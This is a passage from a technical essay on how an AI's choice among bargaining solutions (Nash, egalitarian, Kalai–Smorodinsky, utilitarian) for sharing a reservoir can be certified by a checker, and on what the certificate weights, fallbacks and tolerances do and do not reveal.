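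But different policies can have the same payoffs. When the channel can't be repaired, the Nash outcome is (6, 5), reached by a fair coin toss between the two releases. If the AI could also divide the water so that the payoffs were certain to be (6, 5), the same certificate would cover both policies, even though the coin toss leaves one party with nothing. In the market, too, *Matching Markets* notes that the payoffs and prices are unique, but the divisions that achieve them can form a polytope.

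If the parties rule out lotteries, the certificate may not exist. For example, when the channel is beyond repair, coasting has the largest Nash product, 25, but it fails the ratio test, and no weights could prove it efficient either. With many indivisible goods, even finding the division with the largest Nash product is NP-hard.

*Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2017) avoids this by looking for a division of whole goods that would still be efficient if the goods could be split. Prices guide the search, and a linear program can verify the result. The division only approximates the Nash outcome, but its Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' values, is within a factor of 1.45 of the maximum.

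### Rational and irrational solutions

A checker that works with exact fractions needs a solution made of fractions. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) proves that two-party problems with linear constraints and rational data always have one. A selector can find it using only a linear programming solver, by searching along the frontier for the edge or corner that contains it. At the corner (8, 6), the adjoining edges correspond to weight ratios of 1 to 2 and 3 to 2. The ratio of the Nash weights, 3 to 4, lies between them, so the corner is the solution.

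The result also covers parties with unequal *clout*, a number agreed on beforehand for each party and used as its exponent in the Nash product. If Farms had a clout of 2 and Town 1, the outcome would be a lottery worth 20/3 to each. In the ratio test, Farms' ratio would count twice, and the limit would be 3 instead of 2. The checker must know the clouts in advance, because a selector who could choose them freely could get a certificate for any efficient policy that gives everyone a gain.

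With three parties, even a simple problem can have an irrational solution. Suppose the AI chooses between one plan worth (1, 0, 2) to the parties and another worth (0, 1, 1). If it picks the first with probability *x*, the Nash product is *x*(1 − *x*)(1 + *x*) = *x* − *x*³, which is largest when *x* = 1/√3. With two parties, the product along an edge is quadratic, so the best *x* solves a linear equation.

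A curved frontier can make the solution irrational even with only two parties. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 1 and the disagreement point is its centre, each party gets 1/√2. When parties divide resources and each party's value per unit is fixed, there is always a rational solution, however many parties there are.

An MDP with three or more parties has no such guarantee. Without it, a selector who publishes rounded probabilities will slightly miss the exact Nash outcome, and a checker that requires a sum of exactly 3 will reject every policy, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance.

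## What do the other bargaining rules need?

The utilitarian, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid the problem of irrational solutions. In a finite MDP a selector can compute each of them with linear programs, and a linear program whose data are fractions has an optimal solution made of fractions. A checker can therefore test these rules exactly, however many parties there are. The certificates differ in where the weights come from and in how many value functions the selector has to publish for *n* parties:

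| Rule | Source of the weights | Value functions | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The agreement | 1 | None |
| Nash | The selected policy's gains | 1 | None |
| Egalitarian | The selector | 1 | Equal gains |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The selector | *n* + 1 | For each party, a policy that reaches its best payoff |
| Lexicographic maximin | The selector, anew at each stage | At most *n* | None |

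Lexicographic maximin makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Unlike the egalitarian rule, it never passes up a gain for some parties that would come at nobody's expense.

### The utilitarian rule

The certificate for the utilitarian rule is the earlier proof of efficiency, with weights of 1 and 1 and a bound of 14. If the parties agreed to maximize a weighted sum instead, the checker must read the weights from the agreement, as it does with clouts under the Nash rule.

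The rule may not determine a single outcome, because several can share the largest sum. Kıbrıs (2008) notes this in a survey of bargaining theory, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, and suggests a tie-breaker such as the midpoint. With agreed weights of 3 and 2, for example, every outcome on the frontier between (8, 6) and (12, 0) has a weighted sum of 36. The midpoint is (10, 3), and to certify it the selector would also have to prove that the ties end at those two points.

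### Equal gains

Kıbrıs credits the egalitarian rule to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). In the reservoir example, the rule selects a lottery that shares and repairs with probability 5/6 and releases the water to Farms with probability 1/6, giving each party a payoff of 20/3.

Weights of 1 for Town and 2 for Farms prove that no policy gives both parties more than 20/3. With these weights, the state values are 20 for day one and 14 for day two, so no policy scores above 20. A policy that gave both parties more than 20/3 would score more than 20/3 + 2 × 20/3 = 20. The checker confirms that the bound holds, that the two gains are equal, and that the lottery scores 20.

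Here the selector may choose the weights freely, because equal gains already determine the right point on the frontier. Bad weights only give a bound that the policy doesn't reach. Vazirani tests whether any agreement is possible with a linear program that maximises the smallest gain, and the weights come from its dual.

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules depend on the units of utility. Suppose we halve the unit for Town's payoffs, so that every number for Town doubles. The release to Town then has a sum of 24, against 22 for sharing and repairing, so the utilitarian rule gives Town all the water. The egalitarian rule instead gives Town less. It selects (8, 8) in the new units, which is only 4 for Town in the old ones. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes don't change. The parties therefore have to agree on the units before computing a utilitarian or egalitarian outcome, and no certificate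 can show that the units were fair.

### Best payoffs for Kalai–Smorodinsky

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that this is the only rule for two parties that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. In the reservoir example, the parties' largest possible gains are 12 and 10, and the outcome (7.5, 6.25) gives each party 62.5% of its largest gain. The AI reaches this outcome by sharing and repairing with probability 15/16 and releasing the water to Farms with probability 1/16. Weights of 1 and 2 again certify that the outcome is efficient, since 7.5 + 2 × 6.25 = 20, the maximum weighted sum.

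The checker must also verify the best payoffs of 12 and 10. For each, the selector publishes a policy that reaches it and a value function proving that no policy exceeds it. For Town, the policy is the release to Town, and the state values are 6 for day two and 12 for day one. The certificate needs both the policy and the value function because overstating or understating a best payoff shifts the outcome. If a selector could claim a best payoff of 15 for Town, the outcome would move to about (8.3, 5.5). Since 15 is a valid upper bound, the checker could reject the claim only because the selector has no policy that reaches 15.

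Parties who use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, unlike those who use the Nash rule, can't ignore plans that nobody would choose. If a law forbade releasing all the water to Town, the Nash outcome would remain (8, 6), but Town's best payoff would fall to 8 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would move to about (5.7, 7.1). Defenders of Kalai–Smorodinsky regard this as a merit. Driesen (2016) follows Luce and Raiffa in arguing that what people could hope for affects what they will settle for (*Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*).

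*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules as three ways of scoring one multi-objective problem with a reference point, which helps explain why their certificates look alike. But it wrongly states that Kalai–Smorodinsky gives up invariance to the parties' utility scales, which is one of that rule's four axioms.

### Three or more parties

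Suppose an anglers' club joins Town and Farms. The AI can choose a plan worth (1, 0, 1) to Town, Farms and the club, a plan worth (0, 1, 1), or a wasteful plan worth 0.5 to each. The disagreement point is zero for everyone. The equal-gains rule selects the wasteful plan, but a coin toss between the other two is worth (0.5, 0.5, 1), which is better for the club and no worse for Town or Farms.

To prove that no policy gives all three parties more than 0.5, the selector needs weights of 1/2 for Town, 1/2 for Farms and 0 for the club. Town and Farms compete for the same total, so neither can gain without the other losing, but because the club's weight is zero, the proof shows only weak Pareto optimality. Every party's best payoff is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same flaw here.

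The egalitarian rule can fail in this way even with two parties. If the only plans were worth (5, 5) and (8, 5), it would select (5, 5). Kalai–Smorodinsky would select (8, 5), and with two parties and lotteries it is always efficient. If one party could gain without the other losing, the other must already be at its best payoff. The rule gives both the same fraction of their best payoffs, so the first party would also be at its best and could not gain. This argument fails with three parties, because Town and Farms can block each other's gains while both are far below their best.

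Insisting on exactly equal gains can be much worse. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* uses a case like the anglers' without the wasteful plan. The club's payoff under any mixture is then the sum of the other two parties' payoffs, so all three can be equal only at zero, and the rule would choose no agreement. A specification should instead require maximizing the smallest gain.

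Roth also proved that no rule for three or more parties can fix this without giving up another desirable property. In his example, the club gets 1 under any efficient policy. If the AI gains enough options that the parties can reach any payoffs between 0 and 1 that sum to at most 2, the situation becomes symmetric, and any efficient rule that treats symmetric parties alike gives each party 2/3. The club loses a third of its payoff because the AI has more options, even though nobody's best payoff has changed.

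Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, kept efficiency and weakened the monotonicity requirement. His rule applies lexicographic maximin to gains measured as fractions of each party's best possible gain. Driesen describes computing it by raising all the fractions together until some parties can't go higher, fixing those parties, and continuing with the rest. At least one party is fixed at each stage, so there are at most *n* stages.

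A certificate can follow the same stages. For the anglers, the weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 prove that the smallest payoff can't exceed 0.5, and that any policy reaching 0.5 for everyone gives Town and Farms exactly 0.5, since a higher payoff for either would push the weighted total over its bound. The checker fixes those two payoffs, and in the second stage a weight of 1 on the club proves that the club can't get more than 1. The coin toss reaches both levels, so it is the lexicographic outcome. In larger problems, a later stage also needs multipliers on the payoffs already fixed, which work like the multipliers on floors.

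The last stage can't replace the earlier ones. Equal weights prove that the coin toss is efficient, but they also prove this for the plan worth (1, 0, 1), which leaves Farms with nothing. In the original reservoir one stage is enough, because the weights of 1 and 2 are both positive and fix both parties' payoffs at once. Imai's version also needs the *n* value functions and policies that establish the best payoffs.

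### The fallback is an input

Every certificate except the utilitarian one contains the disagreement point. Suppose Town says that it could buy tanker water worth 6 to it if the talks failed, which raises its fallback from 0 to 6. Nothing about the reservoir has changed, but most of the outcomes have:

| Rule | Outcome with fallback (0, 0) | Outcome with fallback (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
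| Nash | (8, 6) | (9, 4.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.5, 6.25) | about (9.4, 3.9) |
| Egalitarian | about (6.7, 6.7) | (9.6, 3.6) |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, Farms would fall below its floor of 4, so the selector would have to add the floor as a constraint. The Nash outcome is the same lottery that failed the ratio test when both fallbacks were 0. With Town's fallback at 6, the gains are 3 and 4.5, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, and the lottery passes. A selector could therefore favour Town by using a generous estimate of Town's tankers, and the proof would still be valid.

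As Kıbrıs defines it, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses the fallback twice, as the point from which gains are measured and as a limit on each party's best payoff. A party's best payoff is the most it can get while nobody falls below the disagreement point. This lowers Farms' best payoff from 10 to 7, because anything more would leave Town with less than 6. Proving that 7 is the maximum takes a multiplier of 0.5 on Town's fallback constraint. In a variant by Kalai and Rosenthal, the best payoffs are calculated over all policies, so Farms' best payoff stays at 10 and the outcome is about (8.8, 4.7). The agreement therefore has to specify which version applies.

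Even the utilitarian rule depends on the fallback if the parties may walk away. With a fallback of 9 for Town, sharing and repairing would leave Town worse off than no agreement. Kıbrıs mentions the usual remedy of considering only outcomes that no party finds worse than disagreement. The fallback is then a lower bound with its own multiplier.

The fallback is easiest to compute when the parties have named a default policy in advance, such as keeping the gates shut. The checker can then compute what that policy is worth to each party in the same world model. Davidad's early plan had stakeholders read reports on where the world was heading without the proposed policy, and such a forecast could serve as a default.

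Town's tankers are harder to handle because they lie outside the reservoir. The modellers could add the actions that Town can take alone and define its fallback as the most it could secure with them. The selector would prove this value the same way it proves a best payoff, with a policy and an upper bound. But the model would also have to predict what Farms would do after the talks failed. And if Town computed its fallback for a normal year while the world model described a dry one, subtracting the fallback from Town's payoff would not give its true gain, yet every check would still pass.

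Each party has a reason to overstate its fallback. According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the best-known rules give a party more when its fallback rises and the others' stay the same. Bossert names the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules among them. If Farms answered Town's claim of 6 with a claim of 7, the disagreement point (6, 7) would lie on the frontier. No policy could then give both parties more than they claimed, and a valid certificate would show that no agreement is possible.

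Parties can also waste resources on improving their actual fallbacks. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who dispute some land. Each can move labour from production into "guns", which could also stand for legal costs. Guns improve a party's fallback by raising its chances in an open conflict, but they leave less to divide. The parties know the bargaining rule in advance and choose how much to arm based on it.

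For identical parties, the *equal sacrifice* rule is best for both, followed by Kalai–Smorodinsky and then the egalitarian rule. Under equal sacrifice, each party gives up the same amount from its best payoff, so the fallback matters only indirectly. When the parties are very different or the stakes are low, no rule is best for both. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash rule out of the proofs because it was hard to analyse, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky. A follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, shows that large gains from trade can remove the incentive to arm under the equal-sacrifice or egalitarian rule, while Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

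A party can also manipulate the result by misreporting its payoffs. In an example by Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. The Nash tariff is 1/2 if both are risk-neutral but 1/3 if the candidate is risk-averse, so a risk-averse candidate does better by pretending to be risk-neutral. The parties can reduce these problems by fixing fallbacks and payoffs before the selector starts, but a certificate can't show whether they reported them honestly.

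### Bargaining rules in recent AI proposals

Several recent proposals apply bargaining rules to AI systems. They focus on reaching a good outcome, and none appears to provide a certificate that the outcome is the agreed bargaining solution.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) trains a predictor that serves several groups of people. It measures each group's improvement as a fraction of the most that group could get, and maximises the smallest fraction, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The paper acknowledges that with more than two groups the result may be dominated, which is the anglers' problem. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) steers a generative model towards the Nash outcome, for AI systems that act as intermediaries in, for example, supply contracts. A checker acting for the parties could apply the ratio test to the model's output,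 given the payoffs and a bound over all the alternatives.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would like to move. In its example, one party wants to minimize *x*² and the other (*x* − 1)², so one prefers *x* = 0 and the other *x* = 1. If the mediator simply adds their directions, these cancel at every point between 0 and 1, and the process stays wherever it starts in that range. All these points are Pareto-stationary, but only *x* = 1/2 treats the parties alike, so meeting this local condition does not show that a point treats them alike.

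*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list the stakeholders and possible actions, simulate their negotiation and answer yes or no. The process produces no payoffs or weights, so a checker can test only the model's reasoning.

*Bargaining Over Bias*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, comes closest to an agreement that outsiders could audit. It proposes a "Fairness Debt Contract" whose three negotiable terms are a limit on disparities between groups, a weight for harms, and the amount of accuracy the parties will give up. The paper compares four negotiation protocols in simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. The protocol it recommends, Median-then-Nash, narrows the terms by taking medians and then applies Nash bargaining. This protocol reached agreement in every round, while requiring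 unanimity never did.

Median-then-Nash also scored 4.06 on social welfare, against 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. But the paper defines social welfare as the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction, a utilitarian measure that the Nash rule doesn't aim to maximise. The paper correctly describes the median stage as verifiable and auditable, since anyone with the stakeholders' reports can recompute a median, but it makes no such claim for the Nash stage. If the remaining contracts form a convex set of payoffs, the stakeholders' gains would supply the weights for a certificate, but someone would still have to prove the bound over every contract that the medians left open.

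## What do the multipliers reveal about whose interests count?

The proof that the outcome is efficient includes a weight for each party, whichever rule the parties agree on. The value function bounds a weighted total, so the checker needs the weights. A reader who sees "3 for Town, 4 for Farms" on a certificate may well conclude that the AI cares more about Farms.

The weights are better read as exchange rates. Suppose the AI gives Town as much as it can while Farms gets at least 7. Town then gets 6. If the parties raised Farms' floor to 8, Town would get 4, so Town loses 2 for each further unit Farms gets. The floor's multiplier is therefore 2, and the matching certificate has weights of 1 for Town and 2 for Farms.

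*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. A value trade-off therefore describes what somebody wants, while a multiplier describes what the reservoir allows. The two coincide if a person who could pick any policy on the frontier deliberately picked (6, 7), because anyone who thought a unit for Farms was worth more than 2 units for Town would have given Farms more. If Farms got its floor of 7 by bargaining, the multiplier of 2 doesn't reflect anyone's judgement of how much Farms matters.

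### One policy, many weights

At (8, 6), where the frontier bends, the rate depends on the direction. One more unit for Farms costs Town 2, and one more unit for Town costs Farms 1.5. This is why a whole range of weights proves that policy efficient, while its neighbours on the frontier each have only one valid ratio:

| Outcome | Town's weight ÷ Farms' weight | Cost to Town per extra unit for Farms | Cost to Farms per extra unit for Town |
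|---|---|---|---|
| (7.5, 6.25) | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| (8, 6) | anything from 1/2 to 3/2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| (9, 4.5) | 3/2 | 2/3 | 3/2 |

The weights (1, 1) and (1, 2) are both valid certificates for the policy at (8, 6), so a selector can publish the first pair to look even-handed or the second to please Farms.

Linear programming software usually prints just one set of multipliers. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives an example in which a cost is minimised subject to three requirements. The popular package LINDO printed a multiplier of 0 for the first requirement, although tightening it would have raised the cost by 18 per unit. The dual program had two optimal corner solutions, and LINDO had found the one that gives 0. Ho proves that the smallest and largest multipliers over all optimal dual solutions are the true rates of change in cost for loosening and tightening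 a requirement. According to Koltai and Tatay (2011), most linear programming software gives misleading information in such cases.

The remedy is to publish both ends of the range. For (8, 6), one end is weights of 1 and 2, where releasing the water to Farms ties with sharing and repairing for the largest weighted total. The other end is weights of 3 and 2, where releasing it to Town ties instead. The ties prove that the range is no wider, because beyond either end the release that tied there would score higher than sharing and repairing.

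Even then, a small change in policy can change the weights a lot. At (7.9, 6.05), the only valid ratio is 1/2, and at (8.1, 5.85), it is 3/2. Town's relative weight triples, although each party's payoff changes by only 0.2. The tripling does not mean that Town's interests count three times as much under the second policy.

### Units of utility

The units of utility also affect the weights. If Town's utility numbers double, its weight must halve to certify the same policy, so weights of 1 and 1 become 1/2 and 1, or equivalently 1 and 2. Comparing weights across parties therefore assumes that the parties' utilities are on a common scale.

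Economists adopted Pareto optimality partly to avoid that assumption. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) recounts how Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can compare the satisfactions of different people, and how the field then moved to a criterion that needs no such comparison. Yet the natural proof of Pareto optimality contains numbers that look exactly like comparisons between people.

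The same difficulty arises in the economics of households, where a couple's decisions maximise a weighted sum of the two partners' utilities. Lewbel (2016), in *Identifying sharing rules in collective household models*, notes that economists interpret the weight as relative bargaining power, although it depends on how they scale utility. Lewbel prefers to measure the share of resources each partner receives, which doesn't depend on that scaling.

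The reservoir payoffs could similarly be compared in percentages. With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash weights at (8, 6) prove that no policy can raise one party's payoff by some percentage without lowering the other's by at least that percentage. This stays true if all of Town's payoffs are doubled.

The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about whom a policy favours. *International Climate Policy and Regional Welfare Weights* (2010) derives the regional weights that would justify the burden sharing in the Kyoto Protocol and in a European Union proposal for its successor. The European proposal favoured developing countries when the analysis ignored differences in income, but was "not at all generous" to them once those differences were taken into account.

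### Weights that come out of the computation

Under the utilitarian rule, the parties write the weights into the agreement, so the weights reflect a judgement, at least about how to compare the parties' utilities. The Nash rule's weights instead follow from the solution, and Town's is smaller only because Town gains more.

The Nash weights also depend on bargaining positions. When Town's tankers raise its fallback to 6, its weight rises from three quarters of Farms' to one and a half times Farms'. This happens because Town has a better alternative and so gains less from an agreement, not because anyone cares more about Town.

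A weight of zero is just as easy to misread. The anglers' club had a weight of zero in the proof for the equal-gains rule, yet the coin toss gives it twice as much as either of the other parties. Its weight is zero because its interests don't limit what the AI can do for the worst-off parties.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists have argued for years about weights of this kind. Their integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with one of the climate to compute how far the world should cut emissions. Many of these models maximise the sum of regions' welfare over time and assume that an extra dollar adds less to welfare in a rich region than in a poor one. Without further adjustment, maximising that sum would mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

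Modellers prevent this with *Negishi weights*. The economist Takashi Negishi proved that one can find a market equilibrium by maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income (the utility they would gain from one more dollar). In the procedure Stanton describes, modellers first run the model with no weights and no trade or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in each period to the inverse of its marginal utility and run the model again. An extra dollar now adds the same weighted utility in every region, so moving money between regions no longer raises the total. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, a region with ten times the consumption per head gets ten times the weight.

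Stanton mainly objects that this freezes the existing distribution of income and treats welfare as more valuable in richer regions. It is also inconsistent, because the models count a dollar for less when it goes to a richer future generation but not when it goes to a richer region. Technical descriptions tend to mention only that the weights equalise the "shadow price of capital", and Stanton thinks it very likely that many or most of the policymakers who use the results don't know about the weights. One modeller more frankly called them each region's "dollar voting rights".

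The defence is that modellers did not intend the weights as ethical judgments. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, quotes a modeller who wrote that, if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". On this view, the model only simulates efficient markets, and Negishi weights are a by-product, as Nash weights are, although Negishi weights are larger for those who have more, the opposite of Nash weights.

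This defence is hard to accept once people use the output as advice, because the weights change the answer. Lang ran the well-known RICE model with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers between regions in both runs. With a single world carbon price, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. With prices that could differ by region, equal weights lowered cumulative emissions by 21%, because extra cuts in rich countries more than offset reduced cuts in the poorest ones. Africa accounts for most of the rise in the single price. It has the highest marginal damages and the fastest-growing population, and its own preferred price is more than twice the Negishi-weighted one.

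The weights alone don't show whether the single price will rise or fall. Lang proves that equal weights raise it only if poorer nations want a higher price than richer ones do. If cutting emissions cost poor countries more than climate damage did, giving them more weight would lower the price.

RICE also changes its Negishi weights from period to period, and Lang cites a proof that the result isn't Pareto-efficient, because such weights distort how each region trades the present against the future. The same can happen at the reservoir. Suppose a selector used weights of 5 for Town and 6 for Farms on day one, and 1 for each on day two. Either release, or a coin toss between them, would then score 60, while sharing and repairing would score only 32. Yet sharing and repairing is worth (8, 6), which is better for both parties than the coin toss at (6, 5). A checker must therefore require one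 weight per party for the whole run.

### Inferring a government's weights from its taxes

Public finance economists have tried to work backwards from a policy to its weights, using what they call the *inverse-optimum* method. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, call a tax system optimal if no small reform that leaves the budget balanced can raise the weighted sum of people's gains and losses. At such an optimum, the cost of giving one euro to a group must equal the weighted benefit (Isaak and Jessen, 2023, *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*). The cost usually differs from one euro because people earn more or less when their taxes change. If economists can estimate the cost, they can infer the weight.

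Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, applied the inverse-optimum method to all US income tax returns for 2012. A $1 tax cut cost the government about $1.15 if it went to low earners, but only about $0.65 if it went to high earners, because they earn more when their tax rates fall. The tax schedule would therefore be optimal for a government that gave the poor about 1.77 times the weight of the rich. Hendren mainly treats the weights as prices for moving money between groups. By making taxes less progressive, the government could turn $1 for the poor into about $1.77 for the rich. Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, adds that people can use these prices even if they disagree with the tax schedule.

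Others have asked whether the weights reveal a society's values, with puzzling results. *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* (Lockwood and Weinzierl, 2016) found that US taxes in 1990, 2000 and 2010 implied a weight above 0.6 for the top 1% of earners, on a scale where the average person's weight is 1. Economists usually assume a weight near zero for this group. The implied weight was much lower in 1980, before a reform cut the top tax rate on earnings from 50% to 28%.

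These figures depend on how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. Lockwood and Weinzierl assumed an elasticity of 0.3, a conventional value. Doubling it lowered the top weight for 2010 but left it above 0.4. They conclude that at least one of three beliefs must be wrong: that tax policy reflects the public's values, that the public's view of how much taxes discourage earning is close to economists' estimates, or that the public gives top earners very little weight. They don't think the existing data can settle which.

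Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, calculated the weights on different income groups implied by the detailed tax plans that four Dutch parties submitted for independent costing before the 2002 election. All four plans, including the Socialists', implied more weight on middle incomes than on the poor, and weights close to zero on the rich. The plans differed little from one another or from the existing system. Jacobs and colleagues call the implied weights "political weights", because a party's plan also reflects its wish to win votes and join a government.

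A policy can also prioritise a group while giving it a lower weight than others. Mexico's anti-poverty programme PROGRESA favoured indigenous households, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) estimated in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* that these households benefited so much more than others that the programme's ranking implied an 11.7% lower weight for them. The same allocation can be consistent with a higher, equal or lower weight for the favoured group, depending on how much each group benefits. The paper's method also assumes that any outcome the analyst leaves out has no value.

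All these studies assume that the policy is optimal for some set of weights, and then look for the weights. If the assumption is false, the weights may make no sense. In the main estimates of Jacobs and colleagues, the weights on the highest earners were slightly negative, which would mean that the government could collect more by taxing them less. A certificate's weights are more reliable in this respect, because the checker confirms that the policy maximises the weighted total before anyone interprets the weights.

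### Publishing the weights

The best argument for disclosure is that weights can show a choice that isn't visible from the payoffs alone. If the selector picks the lottery worth (9, 4.5), it has to publish weights of 3 and 2. Farms can then see that the selector gave up 1.5 units of Farms' payoff for each extra unit for Town, and that the Nash rule, with both fallbacks at zero, would have given a policy with weights of 3 to 4. Björkegren and colleagues argue more broadly that publishing implied values lets people debate what a policy is for, as well as who gets what.

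Readers may mistake the ratio for a ranking of the parties. At a corner, the selector can choose a flattering ratio, and even a unique ratio depends on units that the parties may never have compared. Stanton suggests publishing climate model results with and without the weights side by side, which avoids much of this problem because readers can compare outcomes directly. For the reservoir, the selector could list the payoffs under each of the four bargaining rules next to those of the selected policy, and state the exchange rates in words: from (8, 6), one more unit for Town would reduce Farms' payoff by 1.5, and one more for Farms would reduce Town's by 2.

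## How much freedom does a tolerance leave to whoever picks the policy?

An exact test would reject many honestly chosen policies, because rounding and simulation leave a small gap from the optimum. The parties therefore agree on a *tolerance*, the largest gap at which the checker still accepts a policy as optimal. A small tolerance limits waste, but it can still let the selector shift a lot of payoff from one party to another.

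### Gaps and factors

Suppose the selected policy scores S under some positive weights, and a value function gives a proven upper bound B on the score of any policy. The *additive duality gap* is B − S. With weights of 3 for Town and 4 for Farms, B is 48 and coasting scores 35, so the gap is 13. Doubling both weights would double the gap, so most people use the *relative gap*, (B − S)/B, which would stay at 27% for coasting.

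Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, distinguish a solution's gap to the proved bound from its gap to the true optimum, which may be unknown. The first gap is never smaller than the second and can be larger, so an optimal policy can still have a gap to the proved bound.

Switching to a policy that leaves nobody worse off can raise a party's payoff by at most the weighted gap divided by that party's weight. A 1% tolerance on 48 is 0.48, so Town could gain at most 0.16 without making Farms worse off, and Farms at most 0.12 without making Town worse off.

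The definition of *ε-Pareto optimality* uses no weights. A policy is ε-Pareto optimal if no other policy multiplies every party's payoff by more than 1 + ε. Coasting, which is worth 5 to each party, qualifies once ε reaches 1/3. The egalitarian rule's certificate proves this by showing that no policy gives both parties more than 20/3, which is a third more than 5. Coasting fails at any smaller ε because the egalitarian lottery gives both parties exactly 20/3. So at ε = 1/3 the checker accepts coasting, although repairing the channel would give Town 60% more and Farms 20% more.

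Factors also depend on where the payoff scale sets zero. If each party counted 95 units of wellbeing that the reservoir doesn't affect, coasting would be worth (100, 100) and would pass at a tolerance of 1.7%. The parties can avoid this by measuring gains from the disagreement point. Total costs have the same problem, since much of a total may be the same whatever the selector does.

### The square-root law

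Suppose two parties who get nothing without a deal split a fixed sum equally, as the Nash rule requires. If the selector moves a fraction *d* of one party's share to the other, the Nash product is multiplied by (1 + *d*)(1 − *d*) = 1 − *d*², so a tolerance of ε on the product allows *d* to be as large as √ε. A 1% tolerance lets the selector move 10% of either party's share, and a 0.01% tolerance still allows 1%.

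The same limit holds for every two-party problem in which lotteries are allowed. The ratio test divides each party's gain by its Nash gain, and the two ratios add up to at most 2. If one ratio is 1 + *d*, the other is at most 1 − *d*, and their product is at most 1 − *d*².

How much of this freedom the selector has depends on the shape of the frontier near the outcome. When Town's tankers raise its fallback to 6, the Nash outcome is (9, 4.5), which lies on a straight edge of the frontier. A 1% tolerance then lets Farms' payoff range from 4.05 to 4.95, so a selector who sided with Town could push Farms almost to its floor of 4. With both fallbacks at zero, the outcome is the corner at (8, 6), and the same tolerance lets Town's payoff vary only from about 7.77 to 8.08.

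When there are many parties, even a small tolerance on the geometric mean of the gains, the usual measure of Nash welfare, can allow large changes in one party's share. If ten parties split a fixed sum, a 1% tolerance on the geometric mean lets the product of the gains fall by almost 10%. One party's share could then fall by 37% or rise by 48% if the other nine adjusted equally. Garg and colleagues show a similar effect in markets. Every competitive equilibrium reaches at least 69% of the maximum Nash welfare, but in one family of examples a party's payoff differs between two equilibria of the same market by a factor that grows with the number of parties.

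### A bound on the Nash product from any weights

To test a tolerance on the Nash product, the checker needs an upper bound on the best product, which can be derived using any positive weights. Let B be a proved upper bound on the weighted total of the *n* parties' gains. The average weighted gain is at most B/*n*, so by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means the product of the weighted gains is at most (B/*n*)ⁿ. Dividing by the product of the weights gives a bound on the Nash product.

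For the reservoir, equal weights give the earlier bound of 49, weights of 1 and 2 give 10²/2 = 50, and the Nash weights of 3 and 4 give exactly 48, which is the product at (8, 6). A selector who publishes (8, 6) with equal weights has therefore proved only that its product is within about 2% of the maximum. By the square-root law, the true Nash payoff could then be anywhere from 7 to 9.3 for Town and from 5.25 to 7 for Farms. The parties can't tell from this proof that (8, 6) is exactly the Nash solution.

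The bound also works when the exact solution is irrational. In the earlier example with three parties and two plans, the Nash rule picks the first plan with probability 1/√3, or about 0.57735. If the selector publishes 0.577 and the checker computes the weights from the resulting gains, no policy's ratios add up to more than 3.0014. This proves that the product is within 0.14% of the maximum. The true loss at 0.577 is less than one part in a million. Publishing 0.57735 instead reduces the proved gap to about one part in a million.

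### Ties at a gap of zero

A gap of zero fixes every party's payoff under the Nash rule, but several policies can tie for the highest weighted total. If the agreed weights are 1 for Town and 2 for Farms, every (Town, Farms) point on the frontier from (0, 10) to (8, 6) scores 20, so the selector can give Town any payoff from 0 to 8 and still prove that the policy has the highest total.

Slightly different weights remove the tie, but the problem remains. With weights of 1 and 1.9, sharing and repairing is the only optimum, with a score of 19.4. Releasing everything to Farms leaves Town with nothing, but it scores 19 and so passes at a tolerance of 2.1%.

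### Generators' profits in electricity markets

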